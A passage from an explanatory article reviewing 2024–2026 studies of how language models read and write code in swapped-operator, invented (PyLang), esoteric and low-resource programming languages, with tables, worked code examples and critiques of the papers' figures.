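This is partly because more assignments give a model more chances to make a mistake. The median short program assigns a value to a variable 9 times as it runs, and the median fuzzer program 86 times. If a model handled each assignment correctly with a probability of 0.997, it would get through 9 of them without a mistake 97% of the time, but through 86 only 77% of the time. Gemini's score fell further, from a standard score of 69% to 26%. The calculation is rough because the fuzzer's assignments also contain more operators, but it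 shows how a habit that almost never appears in a 20-line program can still cause a mistake in a long one.

### Programs that should stop with an error

A model that has to predict every variable in a long program might apply the rules correctly but lose track of the values. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with a much shorter answer. The model has to decide whether a C⋆ program runs to the end or stops with an error and, if it stops, name the rule that makes it stop. Most of the team also worked on the first benchmark.

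They took 491 valid programs from the same three collections and made five broken versions of each. Each version has a different error: a `break` outside any loop, a `continue` outside any loop, a division by zero, a remainder computed with zero as the divisor, and use of an undeclared variable. With the originals, that makes 2,946 programs. Random guessing would be right about 18% of the time.

This time the unknown symbols did more damage. On the programs written by people, the median loss was 32 points with the unknown symbols and 19 points under the swap. Some of the strongest models showed the opposite order, as these results with K rules illustrate:

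| Model | Standard rules | Swapped rules | Unknown symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99 | 77 | 98 |
| Ministral 3 14B, step by step | 99 | 79 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, step by step | 99 | 81 | 72 |
| Ministral 3 14B, direct answer | 90 | 75 | 32 |

This only seems to contradict the earlier finding, because the swap affects much less in this task. It doesn't change `break`, `continue` or the remainder sign, and it doesn't affect whether a program declared a variable. Division by zero is the only one of the five errors that involves a swapped operator. The unknown-symbol version also replaces `break` and `continue`, and Marinov and colleagues found that models had particular trouble recognizing the two errors involving those keywords in that version.

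The swap should also cause silent mistakes when a program divides by zero. Under the swapped rules the asterisk means division, so `3045 * 0` should stop the program. A model that multiplies out of habit gets 0 and labels the program valid. Marinov and colleagues did find that models recognized division by zero less often under the swap.

The size of the losses is also consistent with this. Each kind of error makes up a sixth of the programs, so a model that missed every division by zero and nothing else would lose about 17 points. The three best models on these programs lost between 18 and 27 points under the swap, counting both notations. This suggests that the strong models failed mainly where the old meaning of a symbol gave a different answer, though it doesn't prove that division by zero caused most of the loss.

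The study points to a second problem in weaker models. When Ministral 3 14B answers directly, its score falls from 90% to 32% with the unknown symbols. Habit can't explain the drop, because the symbols are new to the model. It fails to use the rules it has been given. In a less-documented language, a model can produce wrong code through ignorance, habit or both.

### From swapped operators to real languages

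Real languages seldom turn an operator into its opposite, and nobody designs one with twelve common operators swapped. Python, C++ and several other languages do let programmers redefine operators within a program. Thimmaiah and colleagues give the example of a Python class in which `+` subtracts, so that `10 + 3` gives 7.

The differences that matter in practice are smaller, such as zero counting as true in Lua or a negative index dropping an element in R. One changed rule may be easier for a model to apply than twelve, but it may also be easier to miss, because the surrounding code works as usual and contains no reminder of the change. The swap experiment can't show which effect is larger.

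Another difference is that the experiment's prompt includes the full rules and an instruction to use nothing else. Someone who asks for a Lua function normally supplies no rules, so the model has to recall them from training. If a habit can override a rule in the prompt, it could probably also override one the model only partly remembers, though neither study tested that.

The models are also no longer new. The first benchmark goes up to GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. The second covers only open models, the most recent of which is Mistral's Ministral 3. Developers have since released much stronger systems, which these percentages don't describe. On the short programs, the loss from the swap ranges from 86 points for DS-Llama 70B to 3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that better models rely less on the habit. But Gemini's result on the fuzzer programs is a reason to test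 newer models on long programs before concluding that the problem has gone away.

Finally, both studies test how well models predict what existing code does. A model that writes code chooses its own operators and could avoid the ones it is unsure of, or it could use a familiar pattern without first applying the rules. Testing which it does requires having models write programs in a language with unfamiliar rules, such as the invented language PyLang.

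## Right method, wrong program: tests with an invented language

When a model writes better code in an existing language, such as Lua, after extra training on it, it is hard to tell whether the model learned something new or the training brought out what it had already picked up from older text in that language. An invented language has no older text, so Bannihatti Kumar, Makhija and colleagues (2026) created one called PyLang for *Syntax Without Semantics*, a study from Amazon's AWS AI Labs.

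The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on 2,250 programming problems, one with solutions in PyLang and the other with solutions in Python. Both copies started with the same knowledge of algorithms and trained on the same problems, but only Python had appeared in large quantities in the model's earlier training data. If knowledge of algorithms transfers freely to a new language, the PyLang copy should do almost as well as the Python copy once it has learned the syntax.

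### What PyLang keeps and leaves out

PyLang looks like JavaScript, with curly braces, semicolons and the keywords `function`, `if`, `else` and `while`. It supports arithmetic, text and arrays, but has no `for` loops, classes or error handling. Its standard library contains only `print` and `len`, which gives the length of a text or array. Programmers have to write their own code to sort a list or turn the text "14" into the number 14.

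Suppose a program receives the text `3 14 5` and has to print the sum. In Python this takes one line:

```python
print(sum(int(t) for t in input().split()))
```

A constructed PyLang version is much longer, even with seven lines for the digits 3 to 9 replaced by dots:

```
function solve(input) {
  total = 0;
  value = 0;
  i = 0;
  while (i < len(input)) {
    if (input[i] == " ") {
      total = total + value;
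      value = 0;
    } else {
      digit = 0;
      if (input[i] == "1") { digit = 1; }
      if (input[i] == "2") { digit = 2; }
      ...
      value = value * 10 + digit;
    }
    i = i + 1;
  }
  print(total + value);
}
```

This correctly prints 22. But if the input ends with a line break, the program treats the line break as the digit 0, turns the 5 into 50 and prints 67. Its method of reading each number and adding it to a total is right, but it handles the line break incorrectly.

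The test set has 352 problems. Of these, 251 come from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, and 101 from MBPP, a collection of short everyday tasks that the training problems didn't include. The problems have 771 tests in total, about two each, so some faulty programs may have passed in either language.

### Pass rates

The table shows pass rates in percent. Anthropic's Sonnet models and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 had no training in PyLang, but their prompts included the source code of the PyLang interpreter and some sample code. The fine-tuned models are three sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen 3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters.

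| Model | PyLang | Python | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 46.6 | 85.5 | 38.9 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 58.0 | 87.5 | 29.5 |
| GPT 5.4 | 51.1 | 78.7 | 27.6 |
| Qwen 4B, fine-tuned | 36.1 | 47.7 | 11.6 |
| Qwen 8B, fine-tuned | 38.6 | 57.4 | 18.8 |
| Qwen 32B, fine-tuned | 47.2 | 63.6 | 16.4 |

GPT 5.4's overall Python score of 78.7% is doubtful, because the researchers' separate figures of 45.5% on Codeforces and 83.1% on MBPP would give about 56%. If the separate figures are right, its gap shrinks to about five points. Sonnet 4.5's separate figures are consistent with its overall score.

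Qwen 32B learned PyLang's syntax quickly through fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, 77% of its PyLang programs had syntax errors and 7% passed. Afterwards, only 2.5% had syntax errors, but fewer than half passed. On the MBPP tasks, the copy of the model fine-tuned on PyLang solved 44.5%, while the copy fine-tuned on Python solved 72.3%.

Perhaps the models could already write correct PyLang but gave it too low a probability. Preference tuning is meant to fix that, and Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues tried two versions on the 4B and 8B models. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model writes eight programs for each problem, and training then raises the probability of the programs that pass the tests and lowers that of the ones that fail. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes new programs throughout training and receives a reward for each one equal to the share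 of tests it passes.

Neither DPO nor GRPO closed the gap between Python and PyLang. With DPO, the 8B model reached 39.8% in PyLang and 61.9% in Python, so the gap grew from 18.8 to 22.1 points. With GRPO, it reached 41.5% and 60.2%, and the gap stayed about the same. Both methods need correct programs to learn from, and these were much rarer in PyLang. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, DPO has no correct program to reinforce.

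A third recipe, which also trained the models to describe an algorithm before coding it, left Qwen 32B with similar scores in PyLang (50.6%) and Python (52.0%). The gap narrowed mostly because the Python score fell from 63.6%.

### Rules and examples in the prompt

Sonnet 4.5 reached 58.0% only with a carefully prepared prompt. The researchers tested the parts of that prompt separately:

| Prompt | Problems solved in PyLang |
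|---|---|
| Interpreter's source code only | 16.5% |
| Source code and sample code | 40.3% |
| Source code and explicit rule | 37.4% |
| Source code, sample code and explicit rule | 58.0% |

The sample code shows how to split the input into lines and words, convert digits to a number and append to an array. The rule concerns chained indexing, where `arr[i][j]` picks item `j` from item `i` of an array. PyLang doesn't support it, so the prompt gives a two-step replacement, `temp = arr[i]; val = temp[j]`. The prompt also forbids comments, so it tests two rules.

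All four prompts contain the interpreter's source code, which completely defines PyLang. In principle, Sonnet 4.5 could have worked out the rules and the sample code from it, but including them explicitly in the prompt raised the score by 41.5 points. So models can fail to use the rules in their prompt when they write programs, as they did when they predicted the results of C⋆ programs.

Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues conclude that showing a model how to work within a language's limits helps far more than telling it what the limits are. Their results for Sonnet 4.5 don't support "far more", since sample code added 24 points and the rules added 21. The comparison is also confounded, because the rule on indexing includes a small example and the sample code solves part of any problem that requires reading numbers from text.

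Sonnet 4's results fit their conclusion better. The rules alone lowered its score from 12.5% to 8.2%, while rules and sample code together raised it to 46.6%. But adding a one-sentence instruction to use `print` for output cut that to 22.2%, which changed the score about as much as all the sample code did for Sonnet 4.5. The wording of an instruction may therefore matter as much as whether it is given as a rule or an example.

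The researchers also report that models wrote `for` loops despite an explicit list of constraints, but the prompts printed in the paper don't mention `for` loops. The models could only infer that PyLang had none from the interpreter's source code, which has no such keyword. Using them is still a failure to follow the definition, but a less striking one than disobeying a plain instruction. This failure was also rare with the full prompt. Among the problems that Sonnet 4.5 solved in Python but not in PyLang, it failed only two because of unsupported keywords, compared with 14 for Sonnet 4.

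Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) later compared advice with working code more directly in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They gave coding agents 80 problems in Brainfuck, a language with eight one-character commands. The best agents wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. The researchers then gave weaker agents either a written description of this strategy or the description plus a small library of helper code.

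| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The advice made almost no difference, while the helper code made a large difference for two of the three agents. It contained no solutions to the problems, but it supplied working arithmetic and printing routines, so part of the benefit comes from the agents having less code to write, as with PyLang's sample code.

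### Same algorithm, different result

A model may fail in PyLang because it picks a bad method or because it makes mistakes carrying out a good one. To find out which, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 judge whether Sonnet 4.5's PyLang and Python programs for the same problem used the same algorithm.

Sonnet 4.5 solved 112 problems in Python but not in PyLang, and only 8 in PyLang but not in Python. The researchers say both programs used the same algorithm in 77% of the 112, but their detailed breakdown lists 84 such problems (75%), along with 18 where the algorithms differed and 10 that the judge couldn't classify.

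The algorithms matched on 79% of all problems, including those Sonnet 4.5 solved in both languages. Matches were not clearly rarer among the failures than overall, as they should have been if switching to a worse method had caused many of the failures. PyLang hardly affected the choice of method, since Sonnet 4.5's Python and Java programs matched only slightly more often, at 80%.

To check the judge, three people labeled 50 pairs of programs by hand. Their agreement with one another was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge agreed with the majority on 47 of the 50 pairs (94%). With a sample that small, the judge's true error rate could be between about 2% and 16%, but even 16% wouldn't overturn a result of three in four.

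A bigger concern is the definition of "the same algorithm". One MBPP task is to check whether all the characters in a text are identical. Almost any programmer would compare each character with the first, so a match between two programs on this task is little evidence of how the model reasons. Programs are also compared by their overall plan, so the faulty program above, which prints 67, would count as using the same algorithm as the one-line Python version.

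The finding also doesn't extend to the models trained on PyLang. Qwen 32B solved 90 problems in Python but not in PyLang, and the judge found the same algorithm in 36 of them and a different one in 43. For Qwen 8B, the algorithms differed in 57 problems and matched in 26. When both copies of a Qwen model solved a problem, their algorithms matched 73% to 86% of the time. The researchers suggest that these models switch approaches when the code becomes difficult. "Right method, wrong program" therefore describes Sonnet 4.5's failures well but covers fewer than half of Qwen 32B's.

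### Similar representations

Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues also looked inside the models. As a model processes a text, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, known as an internal representation. Comparing two models number by number is no use, because the seventh number in one need not mean the same as the seventh in the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing how the two models arrange the same examples instead. Their measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), is

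CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

Each row of *X* holds one model's numbers for one example, with each column's average subtracted, and *Y* holds the other model's numbers for the same examples. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose each model represents each example with one number. If one model represents three examples as 1, 1, −2 and another as 10, 10, −20, CKA is 1, because both put the first two together and the third far away. If the second model has 1, −2, 1 instead, it puts the first and third together, and CKA drops to 0.25.

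The researchers compared the original Qwen 8B with its PyLang and Python copies on 60 test problems. In the last layer, CKA was only 0.63 to 0.66 between each copy and the original, but 0.99 between the two copies. The lowest value they list for the two copies is 0.968, in a middle layer, which they round up to "above 0.97". Training on the two languages had changed the model in much the same way, as we would expect if both copies understood the problems alike and differed only in how well they could write the answer.

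CKA can also be high simply because there are few examples and many numbers per example, as Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) showed in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. For random, unrelated data with *N* examples and *P* numbers each, an approximation they cite reduces to *P*/(*P* + *N* + 1). With 60 examples and the 4,096 numbers in each of Qwen 8B's representations, that comes to 0.985. Real representations are far from random, as the values of 0.63 and 0.66 show, so this bias doesn't explain the result away. But a value of 0.99 from 60 problems is hard to interpret without the corrected version of CKA.

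A high CKA value also does not mean that two models will give the same answer. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 models on 800 reasoning problems and found an average CKA of 0.951 where two models gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same one. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023) found that they could often change the CKA value substantially while hardly affecting what a model does. The PyLang and Python copies could therefore have a CKA of 0.99 and still differ in the details that determine whether a loop stops one step too early.

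Experiments that change a model's internal representations give stronger evidence that models store the method separately from the language. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, had models read a request for a function, then blocked access to the request so that the models had to rely on the internal state it had produced. By adjusting that state, the researchers could change which function the model wrote without changing the language. For example, they could replace a function that adds the digits of a number with one that multiplies them, using an adjustment calculated entirely from requests in other languages. This usually worked in the three strongest models they tested. However, they used only four tasks, all of which the models could already do in the ten languages tested. The same separation remains untested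 in a language as new as PyLang.

### How much harder PyLang is

PyLang programs are three to five times as long as their Python equivalents, mostly because PyLang has no library. As with the long C⋆ programs, the extra length makes mistakes more likely, however well a model knows the language.

Program length alone could plausibly produce a gap as large as Sonnet 4.5's between Python and PyLang. The model gets 87.5% of the Python programs right. For a rough calculation, suppose a PyLang program is like four Python programs in a row, each with the same chance of being right. The chance that all four are right is 0.875⁴, or 58.6%, close to the measured 58.0%. The close match is partly luck. Three programs in a row would give 67% and five would give 51%, and much of the extra code is routine code that the prompt supplied. The same calculation for Qwen 32B gives 16%, far below its actual 47.2%.

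The natural control would be to have the models solve the same problems in Python using only what PyLang offers, with `while` loops and no `int()`, `split()` or `sorted()`. If Sonnet 4.5 then scored around 58%, unfamiliarity with PyLang would have little to do with its failures. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues didn't run this test. Instead, they had a model sort the problems by how much the Python solution relies on built-in functions that PyLang lacks:

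| Reliance on built-in functions | Problems | Sonnet 4.5 gap | Qwen 32B gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 238 | 28.2 | 13.0 |
| Medium | 83 | 34.9 | 19.3 |
| High | 31 | 25.8 | 35.5 |

For Qwen 32B, the gap grows with reliance on built-in functions, so the missing library matters. The researchers regard the gap on the "low" problems as a purer measure of the models' difficulty with PyLang itself. But at least 137 of these 238 problems must come from Codeforces, since there are only 101 MBPP problems. In Codeforces problems, a PyLang program has to split up its input and convert the digits by hand, so even the programs for "low" problems are often much longer. This objection is weaker for Sonnet 4.5, which had sample code for those steps and whose gap doesn't grow steadily with reliance on built-in functions.

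The closest thing to the missing control is an older experiment that involved no new language. In *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 199 of the easiest Codeforces problems, then banned techniques such as `for` loops one at a time. The pass rate fell from 16.1% with no bans to 11.6% with one and 7.1% with two. Only 46% of GPT-4's programs obeyed both bans. Restrictions alone can evidently lower a model's score, and a model may keep using a banned technique even in a language it knows well. GPT-4 was a much weaker programmer than Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the drop doesn't carry over to PyLang.

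The Brainfuck experiment supports the same conclusion with stronger models. GPT-5.4 solved 79 of the 80 problems when it could use a Python program to generate its Brainfuck code, but only 29 when Sharma and colleagues made it write Brainfuck directly. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 64 to 27. Both models evidently knew enough about the methods and about Brainfuck to build working generators, so ignorance can't explain most of the drop. Writing Brainfuck directly requires keeping track of a long program made of tiny steps, and PyLang requires the same kind of tracking to a lesser degree.

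But models also fail in new general-purpose languages, where a design as bare as PyLang's can't be the reason. Giagnorio and colleagues tested four models on 227 hard problems in two such languages, Gleam and MoonBit. The models solved between 59% and 89% of the problems in Python and Java, but at most 1% in Gleam and MoonBit. The prompts included no documentation, however, so the models may have failed many of the problems simply because they didn't know the syntax.

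## Which mistakes show themselves and which do not

Most failing programs in Gleam and MoonBit have syntax errors, so the compiler rejects them before they run. Models fail less often in Lua and Racket, which have more public code to learn from, but the programs that fail are usually syntactically valid. The amount of public code in a language therefore seems to affect what kinds of mistakes a model makes as well as how many.

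### Accuracy across real languages

*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on the same competition problems in 12 popular languages. An older test, MultiPL-E, compared languages by translating short Python problems and their tests, which takes separate work for each language. In Multi-LCB, every program reads and prints text, so the same tests work in every language. The table shows pass rates in percent for three of the strongest models on problems from February to May 2025.

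| Model | Python | C++ | Rust | Go | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1 | 72.3 | 70.5 | 69.9 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 74.0 | 75.8 | 47.7 | 56.7 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 63.1 | 55.0 | 62.3 |

Among the 12 languages, GPT-OSS-120B is weakest in Scala, Qwen3 in Rust and DeepSeek-R1 in Go. The amount of public code in each language doesn't fully explain this difference, since it should make all three models weakest in the same language. The developers may have trained their models on different mixtures of code, but don't publish enough detail to check.

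The differences are much larger once the comparison includes languages with very little code. Giagnorio and colleagues ran GPT-4o and o3-mini on their 227 hard problems in nine languages:

| Language | Public repositories, July 2025 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 78% | 89% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59% | 86% |
| R | 981,000 | 55% | 80% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65% | 69% |
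| Haskell | 155,000 | 54% | 84% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 52% | 73% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32% | 52% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 1% | 0% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 1% | 1% |

Accuracy seems to decline slowly over a wide range as the number of repositories in a language falls, and then collapse. Java has about 120 times as many repositories as Haskell, yet o3-mini does almost equally well in both. Racket has fewer than eight times as many as Gleam, but the score drops from 52% in Racket to zero in Gleam. The difference in repositories was larger when the models were trained, because GitHub had only 560 Gleam repositories and 7 MoonBit ones before March 2024, but the pattern still seems to hold.

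Models fail less completely on easy problems. GPT-4o solved 20% of the short MBPP tasks in Gleam and 17% in MoonBit. One task is to compute the volume of a cube, and the MoonBit prompt already contains the first line of the function. The model only has to add `return l * l * l;`, which would also work in Java or Rust. Here, knowledge of other languages carries over correctly, so the model can solve a problem in a language it has hardly seen.

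### Programs that do not parse

Giagnorio and colleagues also identified which failures were syntax errors, meaning that the program broke the language's grammar. In Gleam and MoonBit, about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures were syntax errors, and the share reached 90% for o3-mini in Gleam. In the better-known languages, the share was typically below 10%, except in Java, where it was about 30%, possibly because even a short Java program requires many words and brackets.

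Combining these shares with GPT-4o's pass rates gives a rough picture of what happens to 100 programs for the hard problems:

| Language | Pass | Do not parse | Parse but fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleam | 1 | about 66 | about 33 |
| Racket | 32 | 7 or fewer | 61 or more |
| Python | 78 | 2 or fewer | 20 or more |

Giagnorio and colleagues didn't calculate these numbers, and they depend on the assumptions that the typical 10% limit applies to Racket and that the shares are similar for easy and hard problems. If Racket's share of syntax errors were as high as Java's, about 47 programs would still parse but fail, more than in either of the other languages. Such programs are apparently most common when a model has learned a language's grammar but still makes many mistakes in using it.

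"Parse but fail" includes programs that crash, which a user would notice, and programs with type errors, which the Gleam compiler would report. The number of silent errors in Gleam must therefore be below 33.

*Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026) separates crashes from wrong results when models complete unfinished code in Pharo, a modern descendant of Smalltalk. Averaged over the models before any extra training, 65.6% of the failures were syntax errors, 17.9% were crashes and 16.5% were wrong results that only a test revealed. Wrong results therefore made up just under half of the failures in code that parsed.

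The pattern also holds for TLA+, a language for describing a system's design so that software can check it for flaws. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), at most 26.6% of the models' attempts were syntactically valid, and only 8.6% were correct. Some errors came from other languages. Semicolons, which end statements in C and Java but don't exist in TLA+, were the first error in 4% to 5% of failures under two prompting methods.

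Chen et al. (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?*, give two more examples. Python joins two pieces of text with `+`, but TLA+ uses `\o`, so a model that writes `+` gets a compile error. Python also lets a programmer select a character in a text by its position, but the same expression in TLA+ causes an error when the specification runs. Both mistakes are visible, even though they come from Python habits, as `if n % 2 then` does in Lua. A mistake carried over from another language can be silent only if the new language accepts the familiar expression and gives it a different meaning.

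### Answers in the wrong language

Sometimes a model answers entirely in a different programming language from the one requested. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Language Confusion*, measured how often ten models do this. They used three collections of short problems in 13 languages, identified the language of each answer with several detection programs, and then checked whether the answer parsed in that language. The table shows four of the models.

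| Model | Answers in the right language | Of these, parse | Of the others, parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 15B | 74% | 99% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94% | 100% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 98% | 100% | 98% |

StarCoder2 did much worse in a quantized version, which stores the model's internal numbers less precisely so it can run on an ordinary computer. Only 52% of that version's answers were in the right language, though about 99% of all its answers still parsed. All these models are now old. The detection method was also wrong in 1.8% of cases, nearly as often as Qwen2.5 seemed to use the wrong language.

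An earlier version of the paper called the switching "strategic". The current version attributes it to statistical preferences from training, but one passage still describes models as "deliberately defaulting" to languages in which they write valid code more reliably. The results don't show that switching makes valid code more likely. For all ten models, answers in the wrong language parsed slightly less often than answers in the right one. The switches may have happened on harder problems, so a fair test would have the model solve the same problems in the requested language and compare the parse rates. The high parse rates are also unsurprising, because the parser used whichever language the detectors had recognized, and code that a detector recognizes as Python will usually parse as Python.

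Moumoula and colleagues also call Python a "universal attractor". Python was the most common wrong language for five of the ten models, but Java was the most common for four others. The preference for Python is clearer when the user leaves the choice open. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) asked models to start new software projects without specifying a language, and three of them favored Python for four out of five projects.

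Naming the language in the prompt seems to help. On another collection, whose prompts named the language, eight of the ten models chose correctly at least 98.9% of the time, and StarCoder2 reached 93%. The collections contain different problems, so the prompt wording may not account for all of the improvement.

Code in the wrong language is one of the easiest mistakes to notice. A Lua interpreter rejects a Python function at the first line, because `def` is not a Lua keyword. The mistake can be harder to notice when the two languages are closely related. TypeScript is JavaScript with added type declarations, so a JavaScript answer to a TypeScript request may well run.

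### More correct programs and more well-formed wrong ones

Comparing real languages leaves some doubt about the role of training data, since Gleam and Racket differ in many other ways. The PyLang experiment avoids this problem because it tested the same model in the same invented language before and after training. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues reported how many programs had syntax errors and how many passed. The remaining programs parsed but failed, and their share follows by subtraction:

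parse but fail = 100 − syntax errors − passes

For Qwen 32B before fine-tuning, this gives 100 − 77.2 − 7.4 = 15.4%. After fine-tuning it gives 100 − 2.5 − 47.2 = 50.3%. The same calculation for the other models, in percent:

| Model writing PyLang | Syntax errors | Pass | Parse but fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 8B, before fine-tuning | 94.6 | 0.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 8B, after fine-tuning | 4.2 | 38.6 | 57.2 |
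| Qwen 32B, before fine-tuning | 77.2 | 7.4 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 32B, after fine-tuning | 2.5 | 47.2 | 50.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | 27.0 | 46.6 | 26.4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 9.0 | 58.0 | 33.0 |

Fine-tuning raised the number of correct programs and the number of well-formed wrong ones together.

After fine-tuning, programs that parsed were more likely to be correct. Before it, 22.8% of all programs parsed and 7.4% were correct, so 32% of those that parsed were correct. Afterwards, 97.5% parsed and 47.2% were correct, which raised that share to 48%. Sonnet 4.5 solved more problems than Sonnet 4, but the share of parsed programs that were correct was 64% for both.

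Some of the well-formed wrong programs crash when they run, so the 50.3% is an upper limit on silent errors after fine-tuning. A lower limit comes from a breakdown of the 90 problems that Qwen 32B solved in Python but not in PyLang. On 63 of them, or 18% of all 352 problems, the PyLang program printed the wrong output. Another 11 programs had syntax errors or crashed, 5 ran out of time, and Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues couldn't classify the last 11. Before fine-tuning, silent errors can't have exceeded 15.4%, even if no program crashed, so they became more common after fine-tuning.

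PyLang's design makes some of these errors silent. Here is a constructed loop that should add up a list but goes one step too far:

```
total = 0;
i = 0;
while (i <= len(a)) {
  total = total + a[i];
  i = i + 1;
}
```

If `a` holds 1, 2 and 3, the last step tries to read a fourth item. Python would stop with an error message, but PyLang supplies a huge negative number, about −9 quintillion on most computers, and carries on. Anyone who prints the total will see that it is absurd, but if the program only checks whether the total is greater than 5, it takes the wrong branch without any message.

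### Languages that accept almost anything

*EsoLang-Bench* offers more evidence that the kind of error changes with scarcity, though its five languages also differ greatly in what they accept as a program. Besides Brainfuck, the benchmark uses:

- Befunge-98, where a program is a grid of characters and the interpreter can move through it in any direction
- Whitespace, where the commands consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks
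- Unlambda, which builds everything by applying functions to other functions
- Shakespeare, where a program reads like the script of a play

The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the five eccentric languages they solved very few, all from the easiest group of 20. The table shows GPT-5.4's results under three of the prompting methods the researchers tried, with the number of public repositories for each language as of May 2026. The repository count includes only projects whose owners tagged them with the language's name. Python has 684,596.

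| Language | Repositories | Documentation only | Plus three examples | With interpreter feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

Across all five models, the three solved examples raised the pass rate by only 0.8 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance. The best results came from interpreter feedback, in which the model saw its program's expected and actual outputs on all six tests and could revise the code up to five times. Adding a separate model to comment on the errors brought no further improvement.

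The feedback contained the right answers, so it revealed mistakes that would otherwise have been silent. But the same six tests were used for scoring, and a model could have fitted its program to them. Extra attempts also help without feedback. With eight independent tries at each Befunge-98 problem, GPT-5.4 solved 8.8% at least once, two problems fewer than with feedback. Coding agents later did far better in some of these languages.

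The researchers then sorted the failures GPT-5.4 produced with only the documentation. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of the attempts failed before running. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15% to 20% failed before running, while 35% to 60% ran to the end and printed the wrong output. The figures come from the May 2026 version of the paper, and the project's earlier web page breaks the errors down differently.

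The researchers attribute this to scarce training data, arguing that a model with only a little code to learn from picks up the syntax but not how to use it, and that with even less it doesn't learn the syntax either. The repository counts don't quite fit this explanation, because Whitespace has more repositories than Befunge-98, yet every Whitespace attempt had a compile error.

The languages' own rules may explain as much as scarcity does. A Brainfuck interpreter ignores every character that isn't one of the eight commands and rejects only text with unbalanced square brackets. `Hello, world.` is therefore a valid Brainfuck program, in which the comma reads one character of input and the period prints it. A model can produce well-formed Brainfuck without knowing much about the language.

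Whitespace is at the other extreme, at least in this benchmark, because mistakes tend to cause visible errors. GPT-5.4 often put English text or formatting marks around its code, and the benchmark's interpreter rejects any visible character. The usual definition of Whitespace treats visible characters as comments, so a standard interpreter might have run some of these attempts without reporting an error. The output would probably still be wrong, because the spaces in the English text would count as commands.

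### What a type checker catches

Many languages check a program more strictly than Brainfuck or Lua does. In a language with strict type checking, the compiler works out the type of every expression (its category of value, such as whole number, text, or true/false) before the program runs. It rejects any expression whose type doesn't fit where it is used, which can expose an error that would otherwise go unnoticed.

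OCaml is such a language. Here is the odd-number function with the same mistake as in the Lua version, with `mod` for the remainder:

```ocaml
let rec count_odd numbers =
  match numbers with
  | [] -> 0
  | n :: rest ->
      if n mod 2 then 1 + count_odd rest
      else count_odd rest
```

The condition in an OCaml `if` must be true or false, but `n mod 2` is a whole number. If code uses `n mod 2` as the condition, the compiler points to the expression and reports a type error. Even a user who doesn't know OCaml can see that something is wrong, and a coding agent can use the message to repair the code.

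Suppose the repair is `if n mod 2 = 1 then`. The program now compiles and works for positive numbers, but it misses negative odd ones. The remainder of −3 divided by 2 is 1 in Python but −1 in OCaml, so for the list −3, 1, 2 the function returns 1 instead of 2. This is another assumption wrongly carried over from Python, and the type checker can't detect it because both sides of the comparison are whole numbers. The correct condition is `n mod 2 <> 0`.

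*Perish or Flourish?* (Lang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) shows how often compile-time checks miss wrong programs. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5, with its reasoning switched off, 721 programming problems in four languages that check types before a program runs. Compile errors here include both syntax and type errors.

| Language | Pass | Compile errors | Fail a test | Run out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
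| Haskell | 42.3% | 24.3% | 32.6% | 0.8% |
| OCaml | 52.2% | 13.7% | 33.4% | 0.7% |
| Scala | 58.4% | 9.3% | 32.4% | 0.0% |
| Java | 61.1% | 4.6% | 27.5% | 6.8% |

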